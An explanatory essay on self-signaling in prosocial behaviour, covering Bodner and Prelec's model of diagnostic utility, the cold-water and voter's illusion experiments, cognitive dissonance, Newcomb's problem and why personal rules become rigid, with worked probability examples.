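# Self-signaling in prosocial behaviour: acting to show oneself good values, and what this does to later beliefs

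## What it means to signal to oneself

Self-signaling is choosing an action partly for the good news it gives the chooser about their own traits. For example, a person walking home at night drops a coin into a sleeping beggar's cup. The street is empty and the giver will never mention the gift to anyone, but they walk on feeling reassured that they are a kind person. They were signaling to themselves if the prospect of that feeling was part of why they gave, but not if the feeling only came afterwards and played no part in the choice. The gift looks the same to an observer in either case, which is a large part of why self-signaling is hard to study.

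Psychologists and economists use self-signaling to explain private behaviour that doesn't seem to be motivated by money or reputation. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews two decades of such cases. Some people report a die roll honestly even when they could earn more by lying and nobody could catch them. In one experiment, between a quarter and a third of a group of Pakistani men gave up about a fifth of a day's wage rather than anonymously tick a box thanking the US government. Much of the research, though, concerns prosocial behaviour, meaning acts that require some sacrifice and mainly benefit somebody else.

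### The definition and its conditions

Economists use *type* to mean the trait that a person's act may reveal. In the coin case, the type is how much the giver really cares about strangers, and the giver's beliefs about their own type are their *self-image*. An action can have two kinds of value for the person choosing it. Its *outcome utility* is the value to them of what the action causes, which here is that the beggar gains a coin and the giver loses one. Its *diagnostic utility* is the value to them of what the action reveals about their type. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec, who modelled self-signaling formally, introduced this distinction. A person self-signals when diagnostic utility has some weight in the choice, so that the action would be less attractive if it had all the same effects but the person learned nothing from it.

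Diagnostic utility matters only if three conditions hold. First, the giver must be unsure of their type, because someone already certain that they are kind or unkind learns nothing from giving again. Second, they must prefer one answer about their type to the other. Bénabou and Henkel list several reasons why people might: it is pleasant to think well of oneself and to look forward to the life such a person will have, confidence sustains effort, and people who believe in their own virtues convince others more easily. Third, the act must be evidence of kindness, so kind people must be more likely to do it than unkind people, or the giver must at least think they are.

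Most people find the condition about uncertainty the hardest to accept. Loewenstein (2019), in *George Loewenstein Recommends “Self-Signaling and Diagnostic Utility in Everyday Decision Making”*, also starts with a gift to a beggar as a signal to other people, then identifies lack of self-knowledge as the fundamental assumption that lets the same gift inform the giver. The assumption is fairly plausible, since many people don't know how much they would sacrifice for a cause or a friend until the occasion comes. But the giver presumably knows why they gave, and Bodner and Prelec's model directly addresses the puzzle of how the act can then teach them anything.

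### How an act becomes evidence

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Picture 100 people who are, as far as the giver can tell, just like the giver. Sixty are kind and forty are not, so the giver starts out 60% sure of being kind. On an empty street half of the kind people would give a coin, and one in ten of the others would. That makes 30 kind givers and 4 unkind ones, and a person who finds themselves among the 34 should now be about 88% sure:

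P(kind | gives) = P(gives | kind) × P(kind) / P(gives) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.34 ≈ 0.88

Of the 66 who walk past, 30 are kind, so walking past lowers the belief that one is kind to 45%. Deciding whether to put a coin in the cup therefore also means choosing between ending the evening at 88% and ending it at 45%, and a self-signaller pays the coin to gain the 43-point difference.

In this example, a 34% chance of ending at 88% and a 66% chance of ending at 45% average out to 60%, where the person began. People who read their own acts correctly can't raise their opinion of themselves on average, because the possible rise after giving is balanced by the possible fall after not giving. The example also assumes that nobody gives in order to feel kind. If unkind people start giving for that reason, more than 4 of them will give, and giving the coin will be weaker evidence of kindness.

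Economists first worked out this last problem for signals to other people. Suppose someone is watching, and people would value it at $3 to have the onlooker sure that they are kind rather than sure that they are not. An unkind person feels the full loss of every dollar given away. A kind person likes to see the beggar better off, so giving a dollar feels like losing only 20 cents. If the customary gift is $1, unkind people will give too, because refusing would mark them as unkind, while giving costs them $1 and leaves the onlooker 60% sure that they are kind, which is worth $1.80. This is *pooling*, in which all types act alike and the onlooker learns nothing from the act. If the customary gift is $5, an unkind person would lose $5 to gain $3, and so does not give. A kind person gives, because the gift feels like losing $1 and brings the same $3. This is *separating*, in which different types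 act differently and the onlooker can tell them apart. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning that the onlooker reads each act correctly and, given that reading, nobody would do better by acting otherwise.

A sacrifice is a credible signal of a trait only because it is harder for people who lack the trait. A gift that was equally hard for both types to give, and earned them the same reputation, would not distinguish them. Bénabou and Henkel apply both patterns to self-signaling. Selfish people may behave as generously as generous people do, and generous people may give more than they otherwise would to distinguish themselves from the selfish.

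Laboratory studies usually replace the beggar with the *dictator game*, in which one person decides alone how to divide money with another. A player who cared only about money would keep everything, yet most players give something away. In a simple version that Bénabou and Henkel describe, the dictator could take $6 and leave the other person $1, or take $5 and leave $5. Of the 19 people who made this choice, 74% chose the even split. The sample was small, but the result fits a large literature, and people still give even when the experimenters cannot link a decision to the person who made it. An even split, like the coin, is compatible with several motives.

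### The neighbouring explanations

The obvious alternative to self-signaling is *social signaling*, choosing an action partly for what it tells other people about one's traits. People who give to impress onlookers should stop when no one is watching, and there is good reason to think that many do. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, note that anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1% of donations. They also cite Patricia Funk's finding about postal voting in Switzerland, which made it easier to vote but also hid who had voted. Turnout did not rise overall, and it fell in small communes. This doesn't rule out self-signaling, since a person can have both motives, but it does suggest that an audience matters a lot. Bénabou and Tirole describe both motives with the same equations, replacing the onlooker with the giver's own later self. This simplifies the theory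 but makes the motives hard to test separately, because much of what strengthens one also strengthens the other. The natural way to separate them is to study what people do in private, though even then a person may be performing for an imagined audience.

Concern for the beggar's welfare needs no news at all. Someone who wants only that the beggar should have a coin doesn't mind whose coin it is. If a stranger two steps ahead drops one in, and one is enough, they can walk on content. The self-signaller can't, because the stranger's coin is evidence about the stranger. But neither can a person who gives for the *warm glow*, in the usual sense of a pleasure in doing the giving oneself. Bénabou and Tirole make the cut between these last two motives. A joy of giving can be a fixed taste, like a taste for cherries, whereas the satisfaction of seeing oneself as generous depends on what the act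 reveals, and so on the circumstances and on what other people do. (Confusingly, they suggest that "warm glow" may fit the second feeling better.)

To separate warm glow from self-signaling, one has to change what giving the coin shows about the person while keeping the act itself the same. Suppose the person learns that almost everybody gives at this spot, including all of the kind people and nine in ten of the others, and that the beggar is as needy as before. Neither altruism nor warm glow gives the person a reason to feel differently about giving. But giving is now very weak evidence of kindness. Of every 100 people, 96 give, and 60 of those are kind, so giving raises the belief that one is kind from 60% to just 62.5%. A self-signaller should therefore feel less reassured after giving. They need not give less often, because anyone who walks past here is certainly unkind, and the gap between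 the beliefs that follow giving and refusing has grown from 43 points to 62.5. Self-signaling often leads to predictions like this because the choice depends on the difference between what giving and refusing would each show, so a good deed can be hard to refuse even when doing it barely improves one's view of oneself.

*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort of knowing two things that do not fit together, which pushes a person to change one of them. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had Stanford students spend an hour loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs. They then paid some of the students $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. Later an interviewer asked the students how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. Students who had told no lie averaged −0.45, those paid $20 averaged −0.05, and those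 paid $1 averaged +1.35, with 20 people in each group. On Festinger and Carlsmith's account, $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 eased the conflict by coming to like the tasks.

In the beggar example, dissonance mainly affects people who walk past. Someone who believes they are kind but keeps the coin faces a conflict between belief and action, and may resolve it by deciding that the beggar would only have spent the money on drink. Giving creates no such conflict. The two explanations differ most for people who are sure they are kind. Under dissonance, a firmer belief in one's own kindness makes walking past more uncomfortable. Under self-signaling, certainty weakens the motive to give. If someone starts out 95% sure they are kind, instead of 60%, their belief after giving would be only about 8 points higher than after walking past. Self-signaling therefore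 predicts that people who doubt their kindness will be the keenest to give. Bénabou and Henkel remark that people with insecure identities, such as adolescents and new converts, are often the most zealous in affirming them. This fits the prediction, though they offer it as an observation and not as a measurement. The two explanations are harder to distinguish when a person foresees the discomfort of walking past and gives to avoid it.

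The psychologist Daryl Bem thought that the results of dissonance experiments could be explained without discomfort. According to his *self-perception theory* (1967), people often learn their own attitudes as they learn other people's, by observing behaviour and its circumstances. Bem played people a tape of a man praising the peg-turning task. Listeners who were told the man had been paid $1 thought he liked the task more than did listeners who were told he had been paid $20. Their judgments matched Festinger and Carlsmith's pattern although they had no access to the man's feelings, so perhaps the original students had not consulted their own feelings either. Bem limited the theory to cases where inner cues are weak or ambiguous.

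Deciding between Bem and Festinger proved difficult. Greenwald (1975) doubted that any experiment could do it, even where the theories seemed to conflict. For example, reminding people of their original opinion should increase attitude change if dissonance drives it, and reduce it if self-perception does. Zanna and Cooper (1974) gave people a dummy pill before they wrote an essay against their own views. Those who expected the pill to make them tense did not change their attitudes, presumably because they blamed the pill for their unease, a feeling that plays no part in Bem's theory. More recently, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm* (Vaidis et al., 2024) reported a test of 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Writing against one's own opinion shifted attitudes compared with writing a neutral essay, but whether the writers had much choice or little made no significant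 difference. That counts against the core of dissonance theory. It is also awkward for Bem's theory and for self-signaling, since an act done with little choice should be weaker evidence about the person who does it.

Self-signaling adds a motive to Bem's account of inference. On Bem's account, people who notice that they gave to a beggar, and find no other reason for it, conclude that they must be kind, but they don't give *in order to* reach that conclusion. Suppose someone learns, before reaching the beggar, that giving on empty streets is an unusually good sign of kindness. Bem's theory implies that they will think better of themselves if they give, and self-signaling implies that they will also be more likely to give. Lydia Mechtenberg and colleagues, whose work Bénabou and Henkel describe, ran a similar test before a ballot on banning the dehorning of cattle. They told half of their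 participants that people who harm animals also tend to harm humans, and the other half that empathy with animals and empathy with humans are unrelated. The first group was more inclined to vote for the ban, and more of them later reported having done so. Self-signaling predicts this result, and inference after the fact cannot produce it. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because the first message may also have made cruelty to animals seem more serious in itself.

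### From Smith's spectator to the economic models

Long before these experiments, Adam Smith argued in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that we approve or condemn our own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. He thought a person who grew up in complete solitude could no more judge their own character than the beauty of their own face. He also thought selfish passions could lead us to judge ourselves in ways the facts don't support, both when we act and afterwards. Smith's spectator enters into the motives behind an act, but self-signaling depends on having to guess at them, as the observer in Bem's theory does from the act and its setting alone.

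Economists came to the subject through beliefs that people want to hold. George Akerlof and William Dickens argued in 1982 that some beliefs are more desirable than accurate ones. Two years later, the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky published experiments in which people seemed to choose actions because those actions were signs of something good. Bodner (1996), in *Self-knowledge and the diagnostic value of one's actions*, a doctoral thesis that Prelec supervised at MIT, made the diagnostic value of an action central to the problem. Bodner and Prelec later wrote down the model with two kinds of utility. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in a series of papers from 2002 onwards, based their model on the idea that people can usually remember what they did long after they have forgotten why.

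## Acting for good news in the cold-water and voting experiments

An act is *causal* for an outcome if doing it changes how likely the outcome is, and *diagnostic* of the outcome if learning that someone did it changes how likely one should think the outcome is. The two usually go together. Running every morning strengthens the heart, and people who run every morning are also more likely than most to have had strong hearts to begin with. But getting breathless on the stairs is a sign of a weak heart, not a cause of one, so taking the lift to avoid getting breathless does the heart no good.

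An act can also cause an outcome without being a sign of it. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death from 40% to 20% in very sick patients, and doctors give it only to them. Other patients have a 20% risk without it. Both groups then die at the same rate, so knowing that a patient takes the drug doesn't help predict whether they will die, even though the drug saves 20 of every 100 people who take it.

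Giving a coin to a beggar helps the beggar and is also evidence that the giver is kind, so it is hard to tell which of the two motivated the giver. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) looked for acts that would be a sign of something good without helping to cause it. If people chose such an act despite its drawbacks, they presumably did so for the good news.

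### An arm in cold water

According to the Stanford University News Service, the experimenters told 38 Stanford undergraduates that the study was about how rapid temperature changes affect heart rate after exercise. Each student held a hand and forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer stand it. The experimenters then said that people are born with one of two types of heart, one of which brings more illness and an earlier death, and showed the students charts of how long people with each type live. They also said that a second dip, after exercise, could reveal a person's type. Half of the students heard that people with the healthier heart tolerate cold for longer after exercise, and the other half heard that they tolerate it for less time. Everyone then pedalled an exercise bike for a minute and put their arm back in the water.

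Telling the two groups opposite stories was important because tiredness, practice and the exercise itself might all change how long a person can bear cold water, but should do so in the same way for both groups. Most students shifted in the direction they had been told meant a long life, either keeping their arms in the water longer or taking them out sooner. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) describes them as "cheating on their own diagnosis".

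It is strange that this kind of cheating comforts anyone. Suppose half of all people have the good heart, and that 70% of them last longer after exercise, compared with 30% of everyone else. A student who lasts longer can then be 70% sure of having the good heart, but only if the difference came from the heart. Students with either type of heart can force themselves to hold on longer. If they all do, lasting longer is equally common in both groups and the student is back at 50%. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, give the general rule that when someone deliberately causes an event, it stops being evidence of its normal causes, just as a barometer needle is no guide to the weather while someone is pushing it.

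So the students could take their own performance as good news only if they didn't think they had produced it on purpose. After the second dip, the experimenters asked them whether they had deliberately changed how long they kept their arm in the water. According to *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), a popular account of the study, 29 of the 38 denied it. The other 9 admitted it, though many did so indirectly, by saying that the water had changed temperature (it hadn't). About 60% of those who denied it believed they had the good heart, compared with about 20% of those who admitted it.

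One would expect this pattern if the deniers were taking their own behaviour at face value, which is how Bodner and Prelec later explained it. But the percentages represent roughly 17 of 29 people and 2 of 9, and by an exact test, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. The students also sorted themselves into the two groups. A student whose tolerance really had changed without effort would truthfully deny trying, and would have good reason to believe the news.

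The water may actually have hurt less for quite a few of the students, because pain depends partly on what people expect to feel. A student who hopes to have the good heart, and has just heard that good hearts make cold water easier to bear, may expect less pain and therefore feel less. On this explanation, the students' hopes still affected the result, but nobody chose to endure more pain to get good news, so they had nothing to deny. Telling the two groups opposite things doesn't rule this out, because expectation would also push their results in opposite directions. Some of the students who denied it may also have known what they had done and preferred not to admit it to an experimenter.

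Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students who denied trying to shift their tolerance had deceived themselves in a strong sense: they believed that they had tried, also believed that they had not, and were unaware of the first belief. The philosopher Alfred Mele, whom Mijović-Prelec and Prelec quote, gives a simpler explanation. The students' desire for a long life led them both to try to shift their tolerance and to believe that they weren't trying. This explanation doesn't require them to know the truth and hide it from themselves.

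Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that this explanation attributes too much to bias. A bias can affect how a person weighs evidence, but these students produced the evidence themselves. To do that, something in them had to register both when they would naturally have stopped and when they actually stopped, whether earlier or later. The same researchers describe a stroke patient who seemed unaware of anything on his left. When a target appeared there, he denied seeing it, but he did so much faster than when there was no target at all. He had evidently noticed that there was no point in searching further. His case is striking, but his condition was very different from that of healthy undergraduates. The objection does show that something in the students must have kept track of their natural limit. But a person who is late for a train can walk faster without having any belief about their usual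 pace, and the experiment can't show whether the students' tracking amounted to a belief.

 

### The voter's illusion

The second experiment was about why millions of people vote in large elections even though one vote almost never decides the result. Quattrone and Tversky suspected that people treat their own decision as a sign of what others like them will do. Someone who thinks "if I stay at home, so will everyone like me" has a strong reason to vote, even though staying at home wouldn't cause anyone else to do the same. They called this the *voter's illusion*.

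They asked 315 undergraduates to imagine an election. In the set-up described in Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of graduate students' notes, each student supported Party A. Party A and its rival each had 4 million supporters, and another 4 million voters were independent. Some students read that the two parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the result. The others read that the independents would split evenly, so the party whose supporters turned out in greater numbers would win.

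A single vote counts for the same under both theories, but it is a sign of victory only under the theory about party turnout. Suppose a supporter thinks it equally likely that 60% or 50% of Party A will vote, and expects 55% of the other party to do so. At 60%, Party A wins by 2.4 million votes to 2.2 million, and at 50% it loses by 2.2 million to 2 million. If the supporter treats their own decision as a sample of one from the party, then:

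P(win | I vote) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 55%

P(win | I stay at home) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 44%

The party's chance of winning therefore seems ten points higher if the supporter votes, although the vote itself would matter only if the parties were otherwise tied or one vote apart. If the independents decide the election, the supporter's choice doesn't indicate what the independents will do, so the party's chance of winning is the same whether or not the supporter votes.

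As Quattrone and Tversky predicted, more students said they would vote when party turnout was supposed to decide the election. They were also more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters of Party A, which complicates the result. A student who votes because they think it will bring other people to the polls is making a mistake about causes, not acting for good news. The cold-water experiment is less open to this explanation, since few people would suppose that keeping an arm in cold water changes the heart they were born with.

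Wikisum also objects that people may not behave in a real election as they say they would in an imaginary one. The theory about party turnout may simply have made the students feel more responsible for their side. Even if the illusion is real, the good news here is about other voters, so voting is self-signaling only if voters also care what kind of citizen they are.

### Newcomb's problem and the case against acting for news

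Philosophers had already been arguing about whether it can be rational to choose an act because it is a good sign. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, imagined a being that has predicted people's choices many times and, as far as anyone knows, has never been wrong. The being presents two boxes, and a player can take both or only the closed one. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted the player would take both. The being has already made its prediction and filled the boxes when the player chooses.

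Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. Players who take only the closed box can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Players who take both can expect 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. This seems to favour taking one box, as would the same calculation for any predictor that was right more than 50.05% of the time. But the money is already in place, so whatever the closed box contains, a player who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more than if they had taken only that one.

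Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported a laboratory version of the problem in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). A computer program that had supposedly analysed the players' earlier choices served as the predictor, and most players chose the single box. Shafir and Tversky saw this as a failure to think through the outcome in each possible case. They compared it with the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player earns more by competing than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. People cooperated more often when they didn't know the other player's move than when they did.

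One would expect this if people were choosing partly for good news. While the other player's move is unknown, cooperating can feel like a sign that the other will cooperate too. Once the move is known, cooperating no longer gives any news about it. Shafir and Tversky used *quasi-magical thinking* to describe people acting as if they could influence such an outcome without really believing they can. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, also from 1992, they suggest a more ordinary explanation. People may have one reason for choosing an option if an event happens and a different reason if it doesn't, and may lose sight of both when they don't know which is the case.

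The students in the cold water faced a problem of the same form, with the heart in place of the closed box. Take a student who has heard that lasting longer is the good sign, and who has reached their natural limit. The argument against holding on goes like this:

1. The student already has one type of heart or the other, and holding on won't change it.
2. If the heart is good, holding on adds pain and leaves the heart as good as it was.
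3. If the heart is bad, holding on adds pain and leaves the heart as bad as it was.
4. When a person can't influence which possibility is true, and one option is worse under every possibility, they should choose the other option.
5. So the student should take their arm out.

Richard Jeffrey's *evidential decision theory* conflicts with the fourth step. Under this theory, a person should choose the act they would be gladdest to learn they had chosen, given everything it indicates. With the figures used earlier, holding on goes with a 70% chance of a good heart and stopping with a 30% chance. If a good heart is worth 100 points to the student and the extra pain subtracts 5, holding on scores 70 − 5 = 65 and stopping scores 30. Defenders of the theory can point out that people who reason this way in Newcomb's problem usually get the million. *Causal decision theorists* answer that the predictor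 rewarded these people for the kind of person they are, and that each of them still gave up $1,000.

The evidential theorist doesn't have to recommend holding on in the water, though. Students who feel the wish for good news, and know it is what would keep their arm in, already have the relevant evidence. Since people with either type of heart feel the same wish, giving in to it shows nothing about the heart. Each type of heart then has a 50% chance whichever option the student chooses. Holding on scores 45 and stopping scores 50, so both theories recommend stopping. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, because people can detect the inclination in themselves, like a tickle, before acting on it. *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* contains a general argument against all attempts to reconcile the theories in this way. The defence also depends on people knowing their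 own motives, and most of the students in the experiment denied having this one.

Neither side has yet counted how the student feels afterwards. If holding on brings relief worth 20 points, it is the better choice by 15 points whichever heart the student has. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument are still true, but they leave out the relief, so step 4 no longer gives the student a reason to stop. Because the act causes the relief, a self-signaller can fully accept causal decision theory and still put up with discomfort to get good news, much as someone might pay for a massage. But the relief rests on a doubtful belief, which the student would lose by reading the evidence correctly. A false belief can also do harm, for example if a student with a bad heart stops seeing a doctor.

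### Vague feedback and denied effort

People don't generally confuse signs with causes when they make decisions. In *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009), Hagmayer and Sloman found that participants chose according to the causal structure of the situations they read about. If people normally think this way, those who act for good news must somehow avoid seeing their own act as an intervention.

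Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, in *Self-deception requires vagueness* (2010), proposed that people need some imprecision to deceive themselves. In four experiments, participants tracked dots as quickly as they could. The researchers told some of them that speed was a sign of above-average intelligence and others that it was a sign of below-average intelligence. They also gave feedback on performance either in vague terms or as precise values. Participants deceived themselves only when the feedback was vague. An exact figure presumably makes it harder for people to overlook that they have sped up or slowed down, while a word like "fast" leaves room to think that this is simply how they perform. The task also avoids some of the trouble with pain, because expecting to be slow is less likely to slow people down than expecting less pain is to reduce the pain they feel.

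In a later paper, *Effort denial in self-deception*, the same three researchers (Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, 2014) suggest that people divide their belief between two explanations of what they did: that they chose it, and that it came from something outside their conscious control. In the cold-water example, lasting longer means a 70% chance of a good heart if the body was responsible and a 50% chance if the student chose to hold on. A student who puts 80% of their belief on the body ends up 66% sure of a good heart, and one who puts 20% there ends up 54% sure. By attributing more of what they did to the body, people can get most of the good news without being certain that they didn't cheat.

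In their first experiment, Fernbach and colleagues linked pain tolerance to the future quality of women's skin. The women changed how much pain they tolerated, but their ratings of their own effort moved in the opposite direction, which the researchers call *effort denial*. This experiment comes closest to repeating the cold-water study, but it doesn't solve the problem of expectation, because if hope made the pain milder, a woman could last longer with less effort and report it accurately. The second experiment found the same pattern when people searched for hidden pictures and believed that their performance reflected their self-control. It is more persuasive because it is harder to see how hope alone could help someone find pictures.

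No direct replication of the 1984 cold-water experiment seems to have been published. Later studies using different tasks support its general idea, but they can't show how large or reliable the original effect was, and the original sample of 38 students was too small to establish that.

Self-control is also closer to kindness than a type of heart is. In work described by Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch studied self-control by changing what a purchase would reveal about the buyer. They offered people virtuous goods, such as apples, and tempting ones, such as cookies, either separately or in a mixed set. Picking an apple shows self-control only if there was something tempting to pick instead. People were willing to pay relatively more for the virtuous goods in mixed sets, and relatively more for the tempting ones when everything on offer was tempting. A cookie might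 also seem less appealing beside an apple, whatever it reveals about the buyer. But people who choose an apple don't have to deny that they chose it. They only have to be vague about why, as does someone who drops a coin in a cup.

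## Bodner and Prelec's model of how an action persuades its author

A giver who knows why they gave seems to have nothing to learn from the gift. Philosophers such as Jon Elster had raised this worry before Bodner and Prelec took it up: if someone chooses an act for its good news, the act may stop being good news. For the coin in the beggar's cup, the argument goes like this:

1. Giving is good news only if kind people give more often than unkind people.
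2. Kind and unkind people both want to believe that they are kind.
3. If that wish is strong enough to make anyone give, it makes unkind people give as well as kind ones.
4. If everyone gives, kind people don't give more often than unkind people.
5. So giving is not good news, and the wish for good news is no reason to give.

But if nobody gives to learn something good about themselves, only people who care about the beggar give. Giving is then excellent news about the giver, so everyone again has a reason to give. Bodner and Prelec looked for stable patterns, in which people have no reason to change what they do after accounting for what each act would tell them about themselves.

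### A type that the hand knows and the mind doesn't

In the model, *q* is a person's type and *x* is something they might do. They choose the act with the highest total utility:

Total utility of x = u(x, q) + λ Σ V(q′) P(q′ | x)

The first term, u(x, q), is outcome utility, which is how much a person of type q would like the result of x if it happened without their choosing it. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, give the example of a compulsory tax that goes to charity. A generous person feels better about paying it than a selfish one does.

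The second term is diagnostic utility. V(q′) is how good it would feel to learn for certain that one's type is q′, P(q′ | x) is how likely that type seems after doing x, and λ is the weight the person gives to such news. Strictly, diagnostic utility is the change in self-esteem, so the value of the person's initial beliefs should be subtracted, but that value is the same for every act and doesn't affect the choice.

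A person's real type appears only in the first term. Two people who start with the same beliefs and do the same thing learn the same thing about themselves, even if one is kind and the other isn't. They differ in how much they like the outcome, which is why their choices can reveal their type. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec point out that this also distinguishes the model from evidential decision theory, whose formula has no separate term for what the person really wants.

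*Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View* (Prelec, 2011) illustrates how a trait can guide a choice while the chooser can't detect it. Its example, adapted from John Monterosso and George Ainslie, is a smoker who is trying to quit. An angel has whispered either that the smoker will never smoke again after today or that they will smoke a pack a day for ever. The hand that reaches for the cigarette heard the message, but the conscious mind did not. Learning that they will never smoke again would be worth 2 points to the smoker. The craving for this cigarette is worth 3 points if they are destined to smoke and 1 point if they aren't. So the hand takes the cigarette only if the smoker is destined to smoke, and the smoker can infer the message from what the hand does. The smoker would learn nothing from smoking at gunpoint or to please a host, because only a free choice depends on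 the craving.

The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people can be ignorant of their own motives because this makes them better at deceiving others. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that it helps people persist with distant goals. People need encouragement long before they reach such a goal, but if good intentions were enough to earn it, they could have it without doing the work. It is therefore safer if the part of the mind that gives the encouragement has access only to what an outside observer could see. Both explanations are speculative, but the model requires only that people can't find out how they would choose just by imagining the choice.

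### Two ways to read a gift

Suppose half of all people are kind and half are not, and nobody knows which type they are. In outcomes alone, giving is worth 1 point to a kind person and −2 to an unkind one, and refusing is worth 0 to both. Being sure one is kind is worth L points, being 50% sure is worth L/2, and being sure one is unkind is worth 0. If L were zero, kind people would give and unkind people would refuse.

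Under *face-value interpretation*, people read their own act as if they had cared only about outcomes. Only kind people would give if outcomes were all that mattered, so people who give become certain that they are kind, and people who refuse become certain that they aren't. If L is 3, an unkind person gets −2 + 3 = 1 from giving and 0 from refusing. Everyone therefore gives and feels sure of being kind, but half of them are wrong because they overlook one of their reasons for giving.

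Under *true interpretation*, people know how much they want good news and correctly allow for it. With L at 3, a pattern in which only kind people give isn't stable, because giving would then prove kindness and unkind people would gain by joining in. A pattern in which everyone gives isn't stable either, because a gift would then leave the giver 50% sure of being kind. That belief is worth 1.5 points, less than the 2 points an unkind person would lose by giving.

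The stable pattern lies in between, with unkind people giving half the time. Of every 100 people, 50 kind ones and 25 unkind ones give, so a giver can be two-thirds sure of being kind:

P(kind | gives) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

This belief is worth 3 × 2/3 = 2 points, the same amount an unkind person loses by giving. They are equally well off giving or refusing, so they have no reason to change. If L rises to 4, being 50% sure is worth 4 × 1/2 = 2 points, and everyone gives.

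| Value of being sure one is kind (L) | Who gives, face-value interpretation | Giver's belief | Who gives, true interpretation | Giver's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kind people | 100% | Kind people | 100% |
| 3 | Everyone | 100% | Kind people and half of the unkind | 67% |
| 5 | Everyone | 100% | Everyone | 50% |

The paradox doesn't arise for people who take their acts at face value, because they never notice that the wish for good news could also have made an unkind person give. With true interpretation and L at 3, step 3 of the argument is false, because the wish leads some unkind people to give but not all of them. Once L reaches 4, people learn nothing about themselves from giving. They still give, because if they refused, they would learn that they are unkind.

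The Calvinists, after whom Prelec names his approach, believed that God had decided before their birth whether to save them, and that good works couldn't change the decision. They still lived by very strict rules. Prelec explains this strictness using the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote that good works were the means "not of purchasing salvation, but of getting rid of the fear of damnation".

When everyone gives, there are no refusals to learn from, so the model needs a rule for what a refusal would mean. Prelec suggests attributing an act that no type would choose to the type that would lose least by choosing it. With L at 5, giving is worth 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 points to a kind person and −2 + 2.5 = 0.5 to an unkind one. An unkind person would lose less by refusing, so a refusal counts as a sign of unkindness. The rule is sensible, but the outcome depends heavily on it, because someone who could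 blame a refusal on tiredness would have much less to fear from refusing.

With true interpretation, people's opinions of themselves still average out to the 50% they started with, and people can even discount their actions too much. Prelec and Bodner describe a person who is not seeking good news about themselves but suspects that they are. In the example, a kind person who gave only to help the beggar, but assumed they had acted as people do when L is 5, would be only 50% sure of being kind when they should be certain. Prelec and Bodner call this "paranoid self-scrutiny" and doubt that it is common.

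Bodner and Prelec think face-value interpretation may be quite close to the truth, because people tend to have too high an opinion of themselves. This is fairly weak evidence, since a flattering self-image can arise in other ways. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec cite a survey in which 94% of university professors rated their professional accomplishments as above average, but each professor may have given most weight to whatever they did best.

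### The moral placebo

Now suppose people start out 90% sure that they are kind. If everyone gives, a giver stays 90% sure, so an unkind person will give once 0.9 × L is at least 2. The value of L at which everyone gives falls from 4 to about 2.2. If people start out only 10% sure, it rises to 20.

With L at 3, an unkind person who begins 90% sure of being kind always gives. One who begins 50% sure gives half the time, and one who begins 10% sure gives about once in 18 occasions. Their real feelings about the beggar are the same in all three cases. Bodner and Prelec call this a *moral placebo*. Thinking well of people, or getting them to think well of themselves, can improve their behaviour without improving their character. The good opinion can also last, because when everyone gives, no one's behaviour contradicts it.

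The effect depends on true interpretation. Someone who takes their acts at face value expects giving to make them certain that they are kind, and refusing to make them certain that they are unkind, whatever they believed before. The difference between these two beliefs is always worth L, so an unkind person who reads their acts this way gives whenever L is more than 2.

The moral placebo seems to conflict with the earlier prediction that people who doubt their kindness will be the keenest to give, because the two make different assumptions about what a refusal shows. In the earlier example, half of all kind people walked past the beggar, so someone who was nearly sure of being kind could do so without losing much confidence. In the moral placebo, every kind person gives, so a single refusal proves that someone isn't kind, and people with a high opinion of themselves have the most to lose.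 Which prediction applies depends on whether people think a kind person might refuse. The theory would be hard to test without measuring that belief, because either result would otherwise fit it.

### Why personal rules are so rigid

Many people who worry about a temptation adopt a rule that forbids it entirely, even when a small amount would do no harm. Suppose, for example, that half of all people have a mild taste for gambling and would like to bet $10 in an evening, while the others have a strong taste and would like to bet $50. Everyone hopes that their taste is mild, and being sure of it would be worth 16 points. A mild gambler loses 1 point of enjoyment by betting nothing. A strong gambler loses 4 points by betting only $10 and 7 by betting nothing.

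A rule of betting exactly $10 would not last. If everyone followed it, each person would be 50% sure of having a mild taste, which is worth 8 points. A mild gambler could then give up 1 more point by betting nothing and become sure, because giving up the last $10 is harder for strong gamblers. Once mild gamblers stopped betting, strong gamblers would have to stop too or learn that their taste was strong. They lose 7 points by stopping but keep the 8 points from being 50% sure, so they end up 1 point better off than if they bet $50 and knew their taste was strong.

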